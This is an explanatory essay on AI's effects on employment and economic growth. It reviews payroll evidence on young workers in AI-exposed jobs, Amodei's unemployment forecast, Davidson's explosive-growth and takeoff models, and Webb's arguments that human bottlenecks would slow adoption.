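The existing operators did worse. Ten years later they were less likely to be working than similar women in cities that hadn't switched, and those with jobs were more likely to be in low-paying occupations. In British manufacturing, by contrast, the older workers kept their jobs. AT&T took decades to automate the whole country, but it usually converted a smaller city all at once. Although turnover among operators was very high, the jobs there disappeared too quickly for voluntary departures to protect those who wanted to stay.

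Young people also did not always find other work so easily. Feigenbaum and Gross found that lost jobs outnumbered new ones in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had left demand weak.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on AI and employment comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll processor in the US. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, mainly using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and tracked employment by age, starting before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 16% relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Experienced workers in the same jobs saw no such fall.

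The August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 16% because they use a simpler measure.

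Almost all of this comes from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Total employment at the firms in the sample rose by 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by 4%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use its model, Claude, which separate tasks people hand over completely from those they work on with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people often hand tasks over, and there was no similar fall where they mostly work with the model. This is the best reason to suspect that AI caused the fall, because higher interest rates or the aftereffects of the pandemic wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

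The size of the gap depends a lot on the data and the adjustments. All the estimates below are from Brynjolfsson and colleagues and compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

| Data and period | Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, November 2022 to June 2026 | None | 18 percentage points |
| ADP, November 2022 to June 2026 | Share of graduates in each occupation | 9 points |
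| ADP, 2022 to 2024 | None | 13 points |
| American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | None | 2 points, not distinguishable from zero |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. This may be because something else has hurt graduates, or because AI is good at what people learn from courses and textbooks. In the second case, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The difference from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, is more worrying. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. It seems fairly safe to conclude that young people are struggling to get into exposed office jobs, but the evidence for applying the 19% to the whole country is much weaker.

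### Studies that find little, or an earlier start

In 2025, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment across occupations. Brookings reports that they found a smaller rise among workers in jobs more exposed to AI. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research extended their figures into 2026 in *What is really happening to jobs?* and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed.

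These results conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in ADP's sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and about 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among the young workers in those groups equals about 0.8% of all jobs in the sample, which is easy to miss in a national average.

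A more serious objection is that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found this, attribute it to interest rates, which the Federal Reserve started to raise sharply that March. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes their estimate, and that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office work.

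They have also conceded that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that the earlier declines probably had other causes. SIEPR finds the later date more plausible for AI, because the models of 2022 could do little of a junior employee's work. Most likely, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom started the decline, and AI has since helped to keep it going.

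Other researchers disagree about whether there is any effect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites work by Lee Tucker, who found that exposed industries hired fewer young people straight after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trend may be older. It also cites a study by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis that links exposure to rising employment up to 2024. SIEPR describes a large Danish study in which AI changed what workers did but not their employment, hours or pay. In the US Census survey of businesses, only 5% report any effect on employment, and as many of those report gains as losses.

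The newest figures show the same split between young workers and everyone else. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that total employment in highly exposed jobs was 0.1% higher in July 2026 than a year before, while employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs was 3% lower. Their employment had been falling year on year for 34 months. The drop in June was 4.3%, according to ADP Research, so one month's change means little. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October update also found faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

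### What the fall in hiring means for Webb's argument

Webb's description of how displacement happens has held up well. He said that firms would shrink by not hiring, that experienced people would stay, and that the young would bear the adjustment. A payroll study published two years later found a very similar pattern in ADP's records.

Webb was less right to call this a "rosy" picture. In his version, young people see that an industry is in decline and choose a better one. If they were avoiding jobs exposed to AI by choice, employers would be short of applicants and starting pay should rise, as he expected for radiologists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between exposure and starting pay for young recruits. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, which SIEPR puts at 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. This looks more like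 employers hiring fewer young people than young people choosing other work, although pay adjusts slowly and AI is only one possible cause.

The reassurance also depends on there being enough jobs elsewhere. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in ADP's sample fell by about 2% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment of every older group grew, so growth in less exposed jobs hasn't fully made up for the losses. The telephone operators' successors did find other jobs, but Feigenbaum and Gross measured that with censuses taken ten years apart. An adjustment that took ten years would come too late for someone who chose a degree in 2020 for a career that stopped recruiting in 2024.

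### Amodei's forecast

In spring 2025, Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% "in the next one to five years", Transformer reports. Goldman Sachs expected unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point while workers adjusted.

Amodei's forecast range runs from spring 2026 to spring 2030. Losses on the scale he forecast had not happened by spring 2026, but the clearest losses are in entry-level office work, as he predicted. The employment gap between young workers in exposed jobs and those in less exposed jobs grew by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace, it would reach 50% in about 2033. To reach 50% by spring 2030, it would have to widen nearly twice as fast. That could happen if adoption speeds up, but even then a 50% gap would be a smaller loss than half of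 all entry-level office jobs, because part of the gap comes from growth in less exposed work.

His unemployment figure is much harder to reach this way. Even if every job held by a 22- to 25-year-old in the two most exposed groups disappeared and nobody found other work, the losses would be about 4% of the jobs in ADP's sample. Unemployment of 10% to 20% would require many experienced workers to lose their jobs too, and there was no sign of that by late 2026.

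## Whether human bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth and full automation

The lags for electricity and the telephone exchange were delays in adopting technology that already existed. Tom Davidson, for whom Rodriguez spoke in the interview, thinks AI could also invent new technologies, including better AI, and that the whole economy could then grow far faster. *Explosive growth* is his term for growth in world output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At that pace, output would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30 (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). Much of his disagreement with Webb is about *bottlenecks*, steps that stay slow or scarce and so limit the whole process when other steps speed up.

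### How AI could speed up growth

The world economy's growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains this acceleration with a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating.

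AI could restart the loop in four steps:

1. AI systems take over research that people do now.
2. The research produces better technology, including better AI.
3. Better technology raises output.
4. Firms spend some of the extra output on more AI systems, which do more research.

Ideas are also getting harder to find, as Webb and his co-authors argued, and Davidson builds their estimate into his reasoning. If $A$ is the level of technology and $X$ the amount of research effort, technology improves by

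$$\dot{A} = A^{\phi} X,$$

and they put $\phi$ at −2.1. Its growth rate is then $X/A^{3.1}$, so every time technology doubles, research effort has to rise almost ninefold to keep growth steady. The number of human researchers can't keep rising like that. The number of AI systems might, because a richer economy can build more of them.

Once machines do all the work, building more of them also raises growth. Today, extra machines soon stop helping because someone has to operate them. If machines that need no operators produce $A$ times their own value each year, their owners reinvest a share $s$ of the output, and a share $\delta$ of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at a rate of $sA - \delta$. With 20% reinvested and 5% wearing out, growth is 1.7% a year if machines produce a third of their value annually, and 30% if they produce 1.75 times their value.

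Davidson put the chance of sufficiently capable AI arriving by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance of explosive growth if it did at more than one in three. Together, these imply a little over a 10% chance of explosive growth, although elsewhere in the report he put it at about 30%. He was somewhat sceptical that explosive growth would happen before the 2040s, because economic data showed no sign of it.

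In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) modelled how quickly AI could go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100%. His best guess was that this requires 10,000 times as much *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In his main simulation, the change takes 12 years if AI doesn't help with its own development and five if it does. When he allowed for uncertainty about the inputs, the median fell to three years. Davidson personally put a 10% chance on less than about four months and a 10% chance on more than 20 years.

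*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same approach, gives median doubling times for world output, which convert to the growth rates below.

| Years before AI could automate everything | Time for output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | About 170% |

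These figures are based on the assumption that firms use AI as soon as developers have built it, which Davidson listed among the model's limitations. He counts a task as one AI can "readily" automate if organisations that prioritised the necessary changes could make them within a year, but AT&T's managers did not prioritise such changes for decades.

### Webb's objection and a fixed 20-year lag

Webb made the same criticism of growth models in general. He told Rodriguez and colleagues that the models assume a discovery reaches consumers immediately, when in practice people such as doctors have to agree to use it. He didn't think any government would simply do whatever AI systems recommended.

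Rodriguez replied, as she imagined Davidson would, that this wouldn't last, because reluctant workers would come round within five or ten years, or retire. Webb answered that AI would go on inventing in the meantime, and each new invention would have to wait for a new set of people to come round or retire.

That is true, but it doesn't show that slow adoption would prevent explosive growth. Suppose every invention takes exactly 20 years to reach general use, and output grows as fast as the technology in use. In 2030 the rate at which technology improves rises from 2% a year to 30%. Until 2050 firms are still adopting inventions from before 2030, so output grows by 2% a year. Then they reach the newer inventions, and output grows by 30% a year. Each invention still takes 20 years to spread, but these delays overlap, so the boom starts 20 years late and is just as large.

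Rodriguez accepted that people would slow things down, but not that they would rule out explosive growth. Webb said that he and Davidson could argue forever, with Webb naming bottlenecks and Davidson dismissing them.

Delay can hold growth down permanently only if the lag keeps getting longer. If technology improves by 30% a year but output grows by only 2%, the economy absorbs about four weeks' worth of inventions each year, and the lag lengthens by about 11 months a year. The gain from adopting new technology sooner would then be enormous. After 20 years of 30% annual improvement, the newest technology is 190 times as productive as what was new at the start, compared with about 1.5 times at 2% a year.

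### How much change an economy can absorb

Later in the interview, Webb did suggest the kind of limit his argument needs. He said there isn't enough spare money for everyone to adopt AI at once, and people still want to eat and fly while firms reorganise. He compared the economy to a boat at sea, whose crew can replace only so many planks at a time, and concluded that there was "some sort of upper limit" on the pace of change.

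Scarce money is probably the weaker half of this argument. If a country's buildings and machines are worth three years of output and it invests a quarter of its output each year, replacing them all would take 12 years. But if the first replacements make the country richer, it can invest more and finish sooner, as in Davidson's loop.

Limits on people's attention and consent are different, because a richer economy doesn't have more voters or judges. Webb remarked that however fast AI moves, "you can always pass a bill to say no". One law can hold back many inventions. For example, a rule that a doctor must approve every prescription applies to next year's AI model as much as to this year's, and it doesn't lapse as models age. This supports Webb's case better than the argument that adoption must wait for people to retire.

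Davidson considered such limits in 2021, including regulation and the time people need to adjust, and thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, though he admitted that he had spent very little time on the question. He pointed out that large economies have grown by 10% a year and that people manage businesses growing by 30%. The second comparison is weak because a business can get workers and equipment from the rest of the economy, and the world as a whole can't.

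He also argued that it would be enough for one country to remove the obstacles. But a country with 1% of world output, growing by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%, would need about 20 years to match the output of all other countries combined, or a little over nine years if it started with 10%. Its neighbours would notice long before then, and some would presumably change their laws.

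### Wiblin on automating the automation

Rob Wiblin largely agreed with Webb about the near future in comments recorded in August 2023, which appeared in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025). Earlier that year he had entertained the idea that ChatGPT would lead to mass layoffs, but he no longer expected them within the next couple of years. He thought generative AI would at first resemble other technologies, creating roughly as many jobs as it destroyed, though particular groups might do badly.

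Webb expected slow adoption mainly because he thought people would remain a bottleneck in working out how to fit AI into a business. He suspected that 80,000 Hours, hospitals and most other organisations would need years to introduce uses of AI that already made sense in theory. He also didn't expect mass redundancies among programmers, because he thought society had so far used programming for "almost nothing" and that cheaper code could lead to much more software.

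Wiblin thought this would change once firms could "automate the automation" by putting one AI system in charge of working out how to use the others. At the extreme, AI would replace the chief executive and senior managers. He suggested this might be five or ten years away, and conceded that predicting a huge transformation but placing it years away could sound like a cop-out. He made an exception for law, where lawyers would probably pass laws to protect themselves. Introducing the recording in February 2025, he said he wouldn't say all of it now but thought it held up pretty well.

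His short-term forecast was right, since the couple of years passed without mass layoffs. His longer-term forecast seriously challenges Webb's case because it concerns reorganising companies, the obstacle that mattered most for electricity and telephones. That work is mostly cognitive, and an AI system that did it well would shorten the lag for every other use of AI. But it would not settle who may approve a prescription or who pays when something goes wrong.

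### The last tenth of the work

Even with no delay, the tasks that machines can't do might hold growth back. Suppose AI does 90% of all work at no cost and everyone moves to the remaining 10%, so that ten times as many people do that work. If every product needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, output can rise tenfold and no further. That is 26% a year if the rise takes ten years, which is nearly explosive, but only 4.7% a year if it takes 50.

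The ceiling is higher if people can make do with more of what is cheap and less of what is scarce. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, which is zero when the proportions are fixed. If AI does a share $\beta$ of the work, and $\sigma$ is below one, output can rise at most by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}.$$

Plausible answers vary very widely. The middle row below uses the value Jones and Tonetti prefer in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), and the last row uses the value implied by Davidson's best guess in 2023.

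| Elasticity | Largest rise in output with 90% automated | Annual growth if it takes 10 years | If it takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10-fold | 26% | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 27-fold | 39% | 6.8% |
| 0.67 | 1,000-fold | 100% | 15% |

Charles Jones, who wrote the paper on ideas with Webb, and Christopher Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links". Their evidence includes computing. Chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing has become much cheaper, but the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. One would expect the share to fall as computing gets cheaper if it can't easily replace other things.

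Automation can be important even with weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their productivity growth through 2023 would have been 87% lower. The gains come from moving more and more tasks to machines that improve faster than people do. The 87% figure depends on using ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

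Davidson's model also has a bottleneck, which is physical equipment. He guessed that if unlimited AI did all cognitive work but no machines or equipment were added, output would rise only about sixfold. Research on computer hardware would go about 100 times as fast, though, which could help produce the missing equipment.

### Human carers and robot nannies

Webb expected humans to keep some of the remaining work because people would want them to. Even if AI automated 90% of cognitive tasks, he said, parents would still want people to bring up their children, and most old people would prefer human care. He thought there might not be enough carers. He foresaw people working less and living better rather than mass unemployment. People spend longer in education and retirement than they used to, and the average American working week has fallen from 70 hours to 35 since 1870.

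Carl Shulman, a researcher who supplied many of the core ideas for Davidson's 2023 model, doubts that this preference would survive much better machines. In an interview excerpted by Wiblin and Rodriguez, he described a robot nanny that would cost almost nothing, be available day and night, never lose its temper, handle medical emergencies and have learned from millions of other children. If incomes were roughly equal, a parent would have to work about an hour to pay for each hour of human care. Shulman thought few people would spend their days and nights looking after someone else's child to pay for worse care for their own. Wiblin, who didn't yet have a child, agreed and said he was already desperate to hire a robot nanny.

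Shulman's argument is persuasive about full-time care, but it depends on equal incomes and on robots that don't exist. Someone who earns £200 an hour earns enough in six minutes to hire a carer for an hour at £20. Human service jobs could therefore survive in a very unequal economy, though that isn't the future Webb had in mind. Parents might also use a robot at night and still want a person in the afternoon.

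The preference may matter less for growth than for jobs. In 2021 Davidson pointed out that if care were the last human job, it would hold the economy back only once it made up a large share of spending. The rest of the economy could grow explosively for a while before then. He also doubted that every country would let care crowd out spending on armies and natural resources, since that would mean giving up power to rivals.

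### Forecasts of growth

In a survey that Davidson cites, economists expected world output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. The survey did not prompt them about AI. More recent forecasts account for AI but still differ enormously. The estimates by Daron Acemoglu and by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel are as cited by Jones and Tonetti. The most optimistic forecast is from Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones.

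| Forecast | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel | Adds 0.7 points a year over a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, if AI continues past patterns | Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry | Growth becomes explosive, and the model breaks down around 2060 |
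| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as expecting AI to be probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. But in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth won't speed up much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. According to Bayesian Investor, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, and the gap between that and 30% comes from expecting automation sooner.

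The results are sensitive to such assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper in which AI raises output by 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the later draft, which has 2060 as its extreme case, Jones and Tonetti still warn that the numbers may change.

### When AI does the research

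Davidson's loop begins with AI doing research, and that has started. Jones and Tonetti mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and language models that now write some of software engineers' code. How much this speeds up research depends on how much work is left for people. If AI took over a quarter of a laboratory's work and the staff could spend the time saved on the rest, they would get a third more done, or twice as much if AI took over half. The real gain could be smaller, because someone has to check the AI's work.

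Research also has weak links. Jones points out that computers do matrix calculations extremely fast, but people still decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions therefore limit the pace of research, however fast the calculations become.

Even if AI made those decisions too, somebody would have to test the ideas, and a laboratory could end up with more hypotheses than it could test. Research would still speed up, since scientists could choose the best ideas from a longer list, but the delay would come from testing rather than thinking.

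Faster thinking therefore brings smaller gains where each test takes a long time. AI developers can try many algorithms on their own computers, while a drug trial needs patients and often years. Davidson's loop could speed up AI long before it speeds up medicine. AI research has limits too, because experiments need computing power and training needs data. Davidson's view is that data bottlenecks will slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, but won't prevent it. He gives this view in the title of a September 2026 article listed in *Tom Davidson*, a profile from Forethought, the research organisation where he now works.
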